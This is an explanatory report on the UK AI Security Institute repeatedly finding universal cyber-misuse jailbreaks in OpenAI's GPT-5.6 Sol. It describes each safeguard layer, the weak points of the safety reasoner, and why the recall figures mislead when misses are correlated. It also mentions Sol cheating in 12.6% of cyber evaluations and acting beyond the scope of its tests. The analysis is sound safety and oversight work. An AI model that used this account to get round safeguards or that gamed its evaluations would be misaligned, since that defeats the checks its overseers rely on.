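# What followed the UK AI Security Institute's finding of universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol

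## The model, the testers and the order of events

GPT-5.6 Sol is a large language model from the American company OpenAI. It went on general release on 9 July 2026. That day, OpenAI disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had found ways round the model's protections against cyber misuse in every round of its tests. The disclosure appeared in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests.

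For the two weeks before that, only a small group of partners could use GPT-5.6, and OpenAI had told the US government who they were. This limited preview began on 26 June and ended with the general release. The public learned of AISI's finding that same day, so its publication cannot have been a reason for imposing the restriction.

AISI reported its results to OpenAI during testing, and OpenAI changed the system in response, so both organisations privately knew of at least some of the weaknesses before 9 July. OpenAI gave no dates for the rounds of testing. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of 26 June, gives a request from the US government as the reason for the preview and does not mention AISI. The safeguards section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published the same day, does not report any AISI test.

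### Timeline

- **2 June 2026:** President Trump signs an executive order on AI and cybersecurity.
- **12 June:** Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, announces that it will disable its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after a US government order.
- **26 June:** OpenAI opens the limited preview of GPT-5.6 and publishes the preview card.
- **1 July:** Anthropic's models return.
- **9 July:** OpenAI puts GPT-5.6 on general release and discloses AISI's finding in the release card.
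- **August:** OpenAI brings out GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for security work.

The Hacker News reported Anthropic's withdrawal on 13 June, and *Every Agent Built on GPT-5.6 Inherited the Ability to Find and Exploit* (Callahan, 2026) dated the end of the controls to 1 July. So the US government was already intervening in the release of leading models two weeks before the GPT-5.6 preview began.

### The GPT-5.6 family and its risk rating

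GPT-5.6 comes in three versions. Sol is the flagship, Terra costs half as much to use, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. According to OpenAI's general release announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), Sol went to ChatGPT subscribers on the Plus plan and above and to developers who build on OpenAI's models, while free users got Terra in the company's coding and office tools. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) also described a broad release, which followed a rollout that OpenAI had staggered at the government's request. The model's safeguards now had to work for public use, after earlier use by a few selected partners.

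OpenAI rates the dangers of its models under its Preparedness Framework, which has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model counts as High for cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that keep hacking operations small. It might do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model reaches the much higher Critical threshold if it could, without human help, write working exploits for unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems, or if it could plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

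OpenAI rated Sol, Terra and Luna High, not Critical. It had never before rated the smaller models in a family High in any category. To rule out Critical, the company ran Sol against widely used, hardened software, including browsers, in campaigns that lasted days. Sol found credible memory errors and turned some into exploit primitives, the parts from which an attacker builds a working exploit, but it never produced a complete exploit. OpenAI attributed this mainly to Sol's poor judgement about which leads were worth pursuing. The company extended the result to Terra and Luna because both are weaker. It conceded that such tests give only a lower bound on a model's capability, since longer runs or better tools might produce stronger results.

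Two outside groups tested the same skills and reached somewhat different conclusions. Sol completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The gap was smaller on expert-level hacking puzzles, where Sol scored 95% and GPT-5.5 scored 85%, with overlapping margins of error. AISI concluded that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security, if someone had already given it a foothold and told it to attack. It added that the simulated networks were simpler and smaller than real ones. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, judged Sol to be level with GPT-5.5 or slightly ahead, though Sol found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used systems in some of Irregular's runs.

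These tests measured what Sol can do when it complies with requests. AISI's finding about safeguards came from separate tests of whether an outsider could get the same help despite OpenAI's protections.

Those protections cannot simply block every request about software flaws, because defenders and attackers need some of the same information. Suppose a program reads a file without checking its length, and an overlong file makes it crash. To repair the flaw, a security engineer needs to find the crash, reproduce it and trace it to a line of code. An attacker wants to do the same, but then turns the crash into a way to run commands on somebody else's machine. OpenAI argued from this overlap that blocking too much is itself a security risk, because defenders lose a tool for testing and patching while attackers switch to other models or to the hacking tools they already have.

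The argument for broad access also assumes that GPT-5.6 helps defenders more than attackers. OpenAI says the model is better at finding and fixing flaws than at reliably carrying out whole attacks on hardened targets, and its own tests support that. Those tests provide little evidence about poorly defended targets, and AISI saw Sol complete a long attack against that kind of target. OpenAI's threat model does include them, since one stated aim of the safeguards is to stop moderately skilled people from attacking unhardened systems in bulk. The company also accepted that the defenders' advantage may shrink as models improve. The argument therefore depends heavily on the safeguards.

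### Safeguards and jailbreaks

OpenAI's safeguard stack has several layers. The company trained GPT-5.6 to refuse prohibited requests. A fast classifier then checks whether a conversation touches on cybersecurity or biology, and passes anything that does to a second model, the safety reasoner. This model compares the content with OpenAI's policy and can block the answer. Sol and Terra also have activation classifiers, which monitor the model's internal activity while it writes and can pause the output for a check. OpenAI also reviews accounts that show a pattern of suspicious requests, and may restrict or ban them. The last layer is a set of access rules called Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives verified security workers more permissive use of the models than other users get.

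A jailbreak is an input or method that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Most jailbreaks are narrow, but a universal jailbreak works across many prohibited requests without having to be redesigned for each one.

Suppose a bookshop's chatbot has instructions never to reveal the ending of a crime novel. One customer asks it to proofread an obituary for the murderer in a particular book, and the chatbot fills in the name. This trick depends on the details of that book, so it won't work on the next one. Another customer discovers a universal jailbreak, a paragraph that can be pasted in front of any question to make the chatbot reveal the ending of whatever book the question is about.

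The difference between narrow and universal jailbreaks matters a lot for hacking, because OpenAI estimates that meaningful help with a serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If every exchange needed its own trick, the attack would take much more effort and the quality of the model's work would fall. OpenAI therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks and worries much less about narrow ones. It aims to make universal jailbreaks take considerable time and effort to find, but doesn't promise to eliminate them, because it thinks some probably exist for any model. By that standard, how long a skilled tester takes to find one matters as much as whether the tester succeeds.

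Developers look for such weaknesses through red-teaming, attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its faults. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran large-scale automated attacks, gave four private organisations access from 3 June and worked with AISI. It also scored the model's resistance to jailbreaks with the other layers switched off, and Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. That score does not directly bear on AISI's finding, which concerned the stack.

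A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests and safeguards. OpenAI published two for GPT-5.6, the preview card on 26 June and the release card on 9 July. The passage on AISI in the release card is therefore OpenAI's account of another organisation's work.

### The AI Security Institute

The British government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023. It does research and has no regulatory role. According to its website, it has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and its work includes testing leading models before their public release. Several of its senior people came from the companies whose models it tests. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, used to lead OpenAI's governance team.

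When OpenAI published the release card, AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Twelve days later the government announced that it would abolish the department and move AISI to the Cabinet Office, as MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reported. The UK government's *machinery of government changes fact sheet* presents the move as part of a wider effort to gather the Prime Minister's priorities at the centre of government. AISI's leadership also changed that summer. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, had been interim director, and by 7 September the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) was writing to Henry de Zoete as director.

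AISI cannot compel a company to share a model and depends on the companies' goodwill, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). The technology minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in October 2025 that AISI tests models before and after release "in voluntary collaboration" with their makers, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It had tested more than 30 models by then. AISI's use of the results is equally informal. In a later answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan said that it recommends ways for developers to reduce the risks.

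The AI Security Institute also cannot stop a release. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of MPs, lists the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The committee observed that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when a company and the government disagree about a model's safety.

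Parliament had discussed a similar case before OpenAI's disclosure. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a House of Lords debate on 16 June in which a peer said that AISI had found ways round the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. The peer asked for a legal power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models before launch. Because this demand predates the news about GPT-5.6 Sol, later calls for the same power are weak evidence that the Sol finding prompted them.

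The question of regulation came up again within days of the release. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reported that on 13 July the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, called for a regulator able to demand access to models and set conditions for their release. In August Narayan defended the government's voluntary system but did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). By October, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan was promising to "legislate wherever necessary" and telling companies not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control, though they faced no penalty if they did.

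The best argument for keeping testing voluntary is that it gives AISI access. OpenAI let AISI see parts of the safeguard stack that no real attacker could see, though no law required it to. A company facing a possible veto might show less, or keep its model out of Britain. The Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, raised the second concern in early December when he rejected calls for compulsory independent testing. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he pointed out that the United States and China dominate the development of advanced models, and warned that if Britain made rules alone, it could be cut off from technology developed abroad.

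## What AISI found and what was left out of the public account

The public knows about AISI's safeguard tests of GPT-5.6 Sol from one paragraph on page 77 of OpenAI's 80-page release card. In the six-point summary that opens the card, OpenAI described its safeguard testing as more intensive than for any earlier release but left out AISI's result. The paragraph on page 77 contains several claims, some much stronger than others.

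### OpenAI's account of the tests

According to OpenAI, AISI tested the system in several rounds, attacking it again after OpenAI had changed it. In every round before OpenAI published the card, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse.

The result is more serious because AISI kept breaking the safeguards just after OpenAI had repaired them using AISI's own reports. If AISI had broken them only once, OpenAI could have hoped that its repair had closed the one important gap. The repairs may still have helped, since each round could have taken AISI longer than the one before, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it did.

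AISI often developed these jailbreaks within hours. OpenAI wanted them to take a lot of work to find, and a few hours of a specialist's time is not much for a method that unlocks many kinds of forbidden help. But "often" implies that some took longer, perhaps much longer, and the testers had advantages that an ordinary attacker lacks.

Some of the jailbreaks worked for long agentic tasks, in which the model uses software tools and decides each next step by itself. OpenAI gives vulnerability discovery and exploit development as examples. Only vetted members of its Trusted Access for Cyber program are meant to get help with similar work, such as large-scale automated vulnerability research or exploits that chain several flaws together. AISI's jailbreaks could therefore give an anonymous user roughly the same help. Defenders have legitimate uses for much of this work, so unlocking it doesn't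 automatically lead to an attack, but it does remove OpenAI's check on who is asking.

A jailbreak that gets past the safeguards can also be of little use if it makes the model do worse work. AISI's jailbreaks appeared to preserve Sol's abilities on public benchmarks of offensive hacking, though OpenAI didn't name the benchmarks or give scores. The loss was small for the best jailbreak found by OpenAI's own automated search. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, under that jailbreak, compared with 83.6% without it.

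The paragraph also contains a forecast, which is the part most relevant to the product OpenAI released. OpenAI says it worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar ones. AISI evidently thought OpenAI had addressed particular examples of a weakness that remained.

AISI had good grounds for this expectation. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher whose AISI team attacks model safeguards, said the team had jailbroken every model it had tried to test. OpenAI also expected that any model could be jailbroken, so a universal jailbreak in Sol surprised neither side. How quickly AISI found universal jailbreaks, and how it kept finding them after each repair, tells us more.

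### Why universal jailbreaks matter most in cyber misuse

OpenAI plans its cyber safeguards around three disasters: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a self-spreading exploit for widely used software, and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into international banking. Each would be a long project for an attacker, so OpenAI worries most about a jailbreak that the attacker can reuse over dozens or hundreds of exchanges.

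A rough calculation shows how much the reuse matters. OpenAI's monitoring system caught 80.6% of the high-risk cyber activity in a deliberately difficult set of test cases. If an attacker's requests were just as hard to catch and the system's misses were random, the attacker would get three requests in a row past it less than 1% of the time, and ten in a row about once in 13 million tries. An attack that needed dozens of such requests would almost certainly fail. With a universal jailbreak, however, the misses are not random, because whatever gets the first request through is likely to get the others through too.

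OpenAI says that without a reusable jailbreak, the effort an attack takes grows exponentially with its length. That holds if one blocked request ends the whole attempt, for example because OpenAI bans the account. If the attacker can try again, the same miss rate means about five tries per exchange, and the effort grows only in proportion to the attack's length. OpenAI's argument therefore depends on its account reviews as well as its classifiers.

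One possible objection to ranking universal jailbreaks so far above narrow ones is that a skilled attacker who can already do most of the work may need only one answer, which a narrow jailbreak could supply. OpenAI would presumably reply that even capable groups, such as the hackers of mid-sized states, lack skills, money, hardware and time at many points in an operation, so one answer rarely decides the outcome. That is plausible for the three disasters above but less plausible for smaller crimes.

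OpenAI set out this ranking in the preview card two weeks before it disclosed AISI's result. AISI therefore succeeded with the kind of attack that OpenAI had publicly said it most wanted to stop.

### What grey-box access gave the testers

AISI had grey-box access, which lies between black-box access, where a tester sees only the answer or refusal a customer would see, and white-box access, which exposes the whole system, including the numbers that make up the model. AISI's testers could read the reasoning that the safety reasoner wrote while deciding whether to block something, and the exact wording of the policy it applied. They could also see in real time how the classifiers labelled each message.

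Suppose an employee read each of the bookshop chatbot's answers before it reached the customer and held back any that gave away an ending. An ordinary customer whose answer never arrived would have to guess why. AISI was like a customer who could read the employee's rulebook, see immediately which answers had aroused suspicion, and read the employee's notes explaining why. This customer could learn from each failed attempt and improve the next one.

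AISI's access is a good reason not to treat "within hours" as an estimate of how fast a criminal would succeed. OpenAI gave similar access to its four private red-teaming organisations, which it says let them probe likely weak points far more systematically than ordinary product access would have. AISI's testers were also unusually experienced. By the end of 2025, Davies's team had spent two years attacking the safeguards of most of the leading AI companies. An outsider would probably be less skilled, would learn less from each failure, and would risk losing their account by sending many suspicious requests. OpenAI has not disclosed whether AISI's testers faced that risk.

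However, inside information only speeds up the search for a weakness that exists either way, and the finished jailbreak may work without that information. Once someone finds an input that gets past the safeguards, other people can copy it, provided that the public system behaves like the one the testers attacked. Only one outsider needs to find and share such an input for others to be able to use it.

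Outsiders have advantages too. They far outnumber AISI's testers, and they can keep trying for as long as the model is on sale. They can work out much of the policy by trial and error. They may not have to do all the work by hand, since AISI announced in February 2026 that it had developed an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. OpenAI doesn't say whether AISI used that technique on Sol. Davies expects attacks, at least those by determined attackers, to become more sophisticated as defences improve.

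AISI's result seems to be strong evidence that Sol's safeguards had serious gaps, but weak evidence of how soon an outsider would find them. To measure that, AISI could have given another team only the access that customers have and compared how long each team took. OpenAI reports no such comparison. It gave testers the extra access mainly so that they would find as many faults as possible before attackers did, and a test designed for that will make the system look easier to break than it is from outside.

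### The earlier test of GPT-5.5

OpenAI was more precise about AISI's spring 2026 test of the safeguards on GPT-5.5, Sol's predecessor. AISI found a universal jailbreak that made the model produce forbidden content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied, including in agentic settings with many exchanges. The jailbreak took six hours of expert red-teaming to develop. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave AISI had a configuration fault, so AISI could not check whether the final set-up worked.

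| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Universal cyber jailbreaks | One | Found in every round |
| Time to develop | Six hours | Often within hours |
| How much they unlocked | Every malicious cyber query that OpenAI supplied | Many kinds of request, including long agentic tasks; no success rate |
| Grey-box access | Not stated | Yes |
| AISI's check of the final fixes | Prevented by a configuration fault | None reported |
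| AISI's own published account | Yes | None by late November 2026 |

OpenAI added a new layer of defence, activation classifiers, after the earlier model, but the comparison suggests that AISI's experts could still often break the defences in hours. If the new layer had raised the usual time to weeks, OpenAI could not have described the results as it did.

It's much harder to say whether Sol was easier or harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.5. "Within hours" could mean two hours or twenty. AISI may also have had better access the second time. OpenAI described the access it gave private testers for GPT-5.6 as unprecedented, and did not mention grey-box access for AISI in its account of the GPT-5.5 test. OpenAI also notes that its regular private red-teamers build up knowledge of its safeguards from one launch to the next, and AISI's testers presumably did the same. If AISI attacked Sol with more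 information and more practice and still needed about six hours, then Sol's safeguards were probably stronger, but nobody outside the two organisations knows whether that happened.

Davies called the time needed to break a model a "pretty rough metric", and the times given in the talk varied widely. An attack that was already public broke one model in about 10 minutes, while another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours to break. On a single model, the team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Between companies, the time ranged from roughly 30 minutes to five hours. With this much variation, a gap of a few hours between GPT-5.5 and Sol would mean little unless AISI had run both tests in the same way.

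In a public competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly harder to break, so Sol's greater ability does not imply that it resists jailbreaks better. Davies attributed most of the progress to companies' deliberate investment in classifiers and in training models to resist attacks. Any improvement from GPT-5.5 to Sol would therefore have come mainly from OpenAI's work on the safeguards.

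### What is missing

OpenAI's account omits most of the details that an outsider would need to judge how serious the finding was:

- The number of rounds and their dates. Without the dates, nobody can tell how much OpenAI already knew when it opened the limited preview on 26 June, or how close to the release AISI last broke the safeguards.
- The hours and the number of testers behind each jailbreak. A rising trend would suggest that OpenAI's repairs were working.
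- Success rates. OpenAI counted Sol's successes in AISI's simulated network attack, but gave no figure for the share of forbidden requests that each jailbreak unlocked, or for how reliably it did so.
- The versions that AISI attacked. OpenAI doesn't say whether the tests included Terra or Luna. Luna runs without activation classifiers, so results for Sol may not apply to it.
- Any test by AISI of the version that went on general release.

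The most important omission is the result of any retest with AISI. OpenAI wrote in the release card that it remained committed to working with AISI, including on additional testing of the model, but it has not published a result from such testing. On 3 August it added material about a different type of attack to the web version of the card. In late August the passage on AISI still had its July wording. *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, a later OpenAI document on Sol and Luna, lists only the models' safety training under safeguards.

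AISI did test Sol again after the release, but for another purpose. OpenAI describes a routine cyber evaluation that began on 25 July on networks built to resemble real ones. AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test, and two of them involved Sol. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* that AISI had deliberately disabled the filters against cyber misuse. The exercise could therefore show what the models would do without those filters, but not whether a jailbreak could still get past them.

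AISI has not published its own account of the jailbreaks. By late November, neither its blog nor its separate list of red-teaming research had anything about them. In the spring, by contrast, AISI itself published the GPT-5.5 result, including the six hours and the fix it could not verify, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported.

AISI has also discussed Sol in public. On 21 July it reported that every model it had tested sometimes tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations, by doing something forbidden or outside the scope of the task. Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). In September, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) compared Sol with a later OpenAI model and came with a full testing report. AISI ran those simulations with the later model's cyber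 classifiers turned off, so they too tested the model's behaviour and not its protections.

The finding about Sol's safeguards is therefore public only through OpenAI's account. OpenAI had little reason to invent a failure in its own product, so the central claim is credible. It had more reason to word the finding mildly and leave out unflattering numbers, and without a report from AISI, readers cannot check whether it did.

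AISI has not publicly explained why it withheld details of its testing. Describing the jailbreaks could help attackers, which is a good reason to keep the methods secret. It is a weaker reason to withhold the number of rounds, their dates or the hours of work, and AISI had released a figure of that kind for GPT-5.5 a few months earlier.

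## What OpenAI changed in its safeguards

OpenAI says in the release card that it improved the system in response to AISI's reports. This is the only explicit public link between the finding and any change in the safeguards. OpenAI does not list the changes, so outsiders have to infer what they might have been from how the safeguards work, how the company repairs those safeguards, and how its description of them changed between 26 June and 9 July.

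### A request's path through the safeguard stack

Someone with an ordinary account might ask Sol to search another company's live website for flaws, combine several into a working attack, and keep trying unsupervised until it gets in. OpenAI's policy forbids this, and the request has to get past five layers of safeguards.

The first safeguard is Sol's own training. OpenAI trained Sol to help with security lessons, debugging and human-led searches for flaws in code, but to refuse to develop advanced malware or run long, autonomous attacks on other people's live systems. OpenAI scored these refusals at 0.981 out of 1 on test cases from real use and 0.998 on artificial ones, compared with 0.928 and 0.975 for GPT-5.5. If the score is the share of acceptable responses, failures on the realistic cases fell by almost three quarters. But Sol did no better than GPT-5.5 against deliberate jailbreaks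 when training was the only defence, so the new training seems to have helped more with plainly forbidden requests than with skilled attackers.

If Sol starts to answer anyway, an activation classifier may detect it. The classifier checks the internal calculations the model performs before producing each word for patterns that tend to come just before harmful content. When it detects such a pattern, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful, then either blocks the answer or resumes it. OpenAI applies this layer only to higher-risk uses, and trains a separate classifier for each model because the patterns differ. In principle, the layer can catch a request whose wording looks innocent, since the model still has to compute the harmful answer.

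Two kinds of topical classifier also scan the messages in every conversation, identifying their subject without judging whether they are harmful. One is an updated version of the classifier OpenAI used with GPT-5.5, and the other is new and based on Sol's internal activity. If either flags a message as related to cybersecurity or biology, the conversation goes to the safety reasoner. Using both makes it less likely that a relevant message is missed, but probably also sends more harmless conversations for review.

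The safety reasoner is a model that OpenAI trained to sort answers by type of threat and block the high-risk ones. For most users, it sets stricter limits than Sol's own training does. It also blocks the large-scale vulnerability research and chained exploits that OpenAI reserves for members of Trusted Access for Cyber.

The safeguards rely heavily on this one model, because it also receives the conversations that the activation classifiers flag. An attacker who learned what it tends to misjudge might get past several layers at once. AISI's grey-box access let its testers closely examine this part of the stack, where a mistake would matter most.

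In the last layer, an account that reaches certain risk thresholds may go to a deeper automated review, and sometimes to a human reviewer. OpenAI can then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, invite the user to apply for trusted access, remove some capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. Companies that build products on GPT-5.6 can attach an identifier to each of their users, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the others. The identifier is optional, but without it OpenAI has a harder time singling out an attacker among a company's customers.

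### How OpenAI repairs a jailbreak

When someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI tries to reproduce it. If the jailbreak works, the company assesses how serious it is, ranks it against other open problems, changes the safeguards and tests it again. OpenAI said in June that it also adds newly discovered jailbreaks to its regular tests to check later versions for similar failures.

Some layers are quicker to change than others. OpenAI says the safety reasoner can be updated "without retraining classifiers from scratch" because it reasons about each conversation. OpenAI does not say which layers it changed after AISI's reports. It used its private testers' findings to improve its policy and system-level safeguards, so it may have used AISI's findings the same way.

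A quick fix may fit the reported example too closely. Suppose the bookshop manager hears about the paragraph that makes the chatbot reveal endings, and describes it in the rulebook of the employee who checks the answers. The employee will now stop that paragraph. But if a customer rewords it, the employee may let the answer through, because the manager banned one example without working out why it worked.

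OpenAI's repairs to Sol seem to have been at least partly of this kind, since it said only that it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" AISI's specific jailbreaks. That doesn't establish that all of those jailbreaks now fail, let alone that OpenAI blocked the whole class of attack.

The same card's opening summary describes OpenAI's normal practice as reproducing, mitigating and retesting, but the passage on AISI mentions only the first two. OpenAI may well have rerun AISI's jailbreaks privately after the repairs, since it had already tried to reproduce them. Even a perfect score would only show that the known jailbreaks had stopped working. Having skilled people look for new ones, as AISI did, would better test whether the underlying weakness remained.

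### What was new on 9 July

Most of the safeguards section in the release card repeats the preview card word for word. These are the main points of comparison:

| | Preview card, 26 June | Release card, 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| Activation classifiers | On Sol and Terra | The same |
| Automated red-teaming | Over 700,000 GPU hours | The same |
| Success of the best automated jailbreak | Cut from 10% to 0% | The same |
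| Private red-teaming | Brief mention of external testers | Own section, with four organisations |
| AISI's safeguard tests | Not in the safeguards section | Own section |
| "More conservative approach" | Absent | In the opening summary |
| Tenfold increase in blocking | Absent | In the opening summary |
| Retrying on a weaker model | Absent | In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool |
| OpenAI's verdict on the safeguards | Sufficient for the preview | Sufficient for general release |

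The activation classifiers, the automated red-teaming and the cut from 10% to 0% were all public on 26 June, so they are not evidence that OpenAI responded to the 9 July disclosure. OpenAI could still have been responding to something AISI had told it privately, if the first rounds of testing took place early enough.

The activation classifiers may also be partly a response to AISI's earlier work. In the spring, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported. OpenAI introduced the classifiers with its next family of models, but it has not given AISI's finding as the reason. Before it added the classifiers, OpenAI already relied on the layered approach for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity.

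A new section in the card may describe earlier work. The private testers had access from 3 June, more than three weeks before the preview card came out. OpenAI mentioned external testers in that card but gave no details, and the public learned more about the testers' work on 9 July.

The "more conservative approach" is better evidence of a real change. OpenAI says it is taking this approach while it continues to strengthen the system against adaptive attacks, in which attackers adjust their methods as the defences change. AISI's testing was adaptive, as was at least some of the private red-teaming, but OpenAI doesn't name either as the reason. AISI had just broken every version of the safeguards it tested, which probably played a part in the decision, though only OpenAI can say how large a part.

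OpenAI also narrowed a claim in its discussion of cyber training, though this smaller change is probably less significant. In the preview card, it wrote that its models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. In the release card, it wrote only that they were better at this than at reliably carrying out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. The narrower claim fits AISI's finding that Sol could attack weakly defended networks. But OpenAI kept the broader claim in the release card's summary and had already used wording close to the narrower one in its 26 June announcement, so the revision looks more like editing than a change of mind.

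The two cards also support different decisions. In June, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards were good enough for the preview. In July, it concluded that they were good enough for general release, although by then it knew of AISI's results. The July decision is consistent with OpenAI's own standard, which accepts that universal jailbreaks will exist so long as they are hard to find. But AISI had often needed only hours to find them, and OpenAI doesn't explain publicly why that was hard enough. The explanation may be in the confidential report on the safeguards that the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, uses to make its recommendation. OpenAI withheld parts of that report because they could help attackers.

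### Automated and private red-teaming

OpenAI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks that would have taken a single A100, a type of chip used for AI, about 80 years. It then tested the best jailbreak it had found on the tasks in CyberGym, where an attacker has to get past all the safeguards over hundreds of uses of software tools.

In the first campaign, that jailbreak succeeded on 10% of the tasks. With blocking switched off, it succeeded on 83%, so the safeguards were already stopping most of its successes. After further repairs, its success rate fell to 0%. This is OpenAI's clearest published example of a complete repair, with before-and-after scores. OpenAI gives no comparable figures for any of AISI's jailbreaks.

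OpenAI's 0% result applies to one attack that it had already found and had worked to stop. It does not estimate how often a new attack would succeed, so it is consistent with AISI continuing to get through. The automated search was also black-box, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, whereas AISI had grey-box access. OpenAI had said that it used human testers because they might try things its automated methods would miss.

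The gap between the two results shows how hard it was to judge the safeguards from the preview card alone. Before AISI's finding became public, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-5.6: The System Card*, guessed that OpenAI's layered strategy was robust in practice for now. This was reasonable, since the card's main test result was a jailbreak reduced to 0%. But Mowshowitz also concluded, from the model's score with the other layers switched off, that someone who cared enough could jailbreak Sol.

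OpenAI has continued its automated test attacks since the release. On 3 August it added a description of GPT-Red, a model it trained to discover new attacks, to the release card. GPT-Red is strongest at prompt injection, which includes hiding instructions in material that another model reads. In GPT-Red's tests, the attacker controlled only a single message. Some of AISI's jailbreaks worked throughout long tasks, so GPT-Red's results provide little evidence about whether OpenAI has dealt with them.

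The four private testing organisations are a closer comparison. They attacked the safeguards for more than a month, using both human experts and automated methods. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to produce forbidden output on several test examples, which OpenAI graded against set criteria. After this first filter, OpenAI tried the jailbreaks on longer tests, such as CyberGym and ExploitBench, because it most wanted to block help with long, autonomous tasks. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards a working exploit.

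OpenAI says that it mitigated all the private testers' findings before launch. This is compatible with its account of AISI's work, though it sounds much more reassuring. It covers only jailbreaks that the private testers had already found, while AISI was predicting that people would find more. OpenAI doesn't say how many jailbreaks the private testers found, whether they were still finding new ones in the last week, or whether they also expected people to find more.

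The private testers had access similar to AISI's, but OpenAI lists the exact wording of its policy only among the things it gave AISI. Knowing exactly what the policy allows and prohibits could make a jailbreak easier to design, so AISI's results may look worse for OpenAI even if the private testers were equally skilled.

Like AISI, OpenAI expected people to discover new jailbreaks. It said so in the launch announcement and promised a new process for fixing them rapidly, alongside its existing rewards for outsiders who report flaws. It had described a similar rapid-response process on 26 June, so this change too had at least partly begun before the disclosure.

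### What the monitoring scores measure

In both cards, OpenAI published a test of its monitoring system's recall, the share of harmful cases that the system catches.

| Recall | 26 June | 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, overall | 81.6% | 80.6% |
| Cybersecurity, users' prompts | 71.6% | 74.9% |
| Cybersecurity, the model's output | 81.0% | 79.8% |
| Biology, overall | 94.8% | 94.8% |

The system got better at catching harmful prompts and slightly worse at catching harmful output, and its overall score fell by one percentage point. OpenAI doesn't say how many cases the test contained. If there were 500, one point would be five cases, too few to support a conclusion.

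All three biology scores were the same on both dates, while all three cybersecurity scores changed. OpenAI therefore seems to have changed either its cyber safeguards or the cyber test during the preview. If it had added new jailbreaks to the test, as it said it does with its regular evaluations, the test would have become harder, and the score could have fallen even if the safeguards had improved.

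The scores are also of little use for judging the risk from a universal jailbreak, because such a jailbreak makes the system's misses occur together. If the misses were independent, the chance of ten harmful outputs all escaping at July's recall of 79.8% would be 0.202 to the tenth power, or about one in nine million. At June's 81.0%, it would have been about one in 16 million.

If the system caught every harmful output except those produced with one particular jailbreak, and that jailbreak accounted for 20.2% of the test cases, the system's recall would still be 79.8%. An attacker who knew the jailbreak would get all ten outputs through every time, and one who didn't would get none through, so the one-in-nine-million figure would not describe either attacker's chances.

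Real safeguards presumably fall between these two extremes. AISI's jailbreaks for long tasks suggest that Sol's safeguards were closer to the second than OpenAI wanted. OpenAI could show how close by publishing the system's recall for each known type of jailbreak, describing the types too vaguely to help attackers.

### The claim of ten times more blocking

OpenAI says that Sol's cyber safeguards block "roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity" than those of previous models. The claim appeared on 9 July in both the release card and the launch announcement. The press report *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 models with new coding push* (Tarre, 2026) repeated it the next day without mentioning AISI's finding. OpenAI gave no underlying counts and did not say which models or what period it was comparing.

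The recall scores aren't enough to establish whether the claim is true. Recall is the share of harmful cases the system catches in a fixed test, but the amount of activity it blocks also depends on how many people make risky requests and how cautious OpenAI decides to be about borderline ones.

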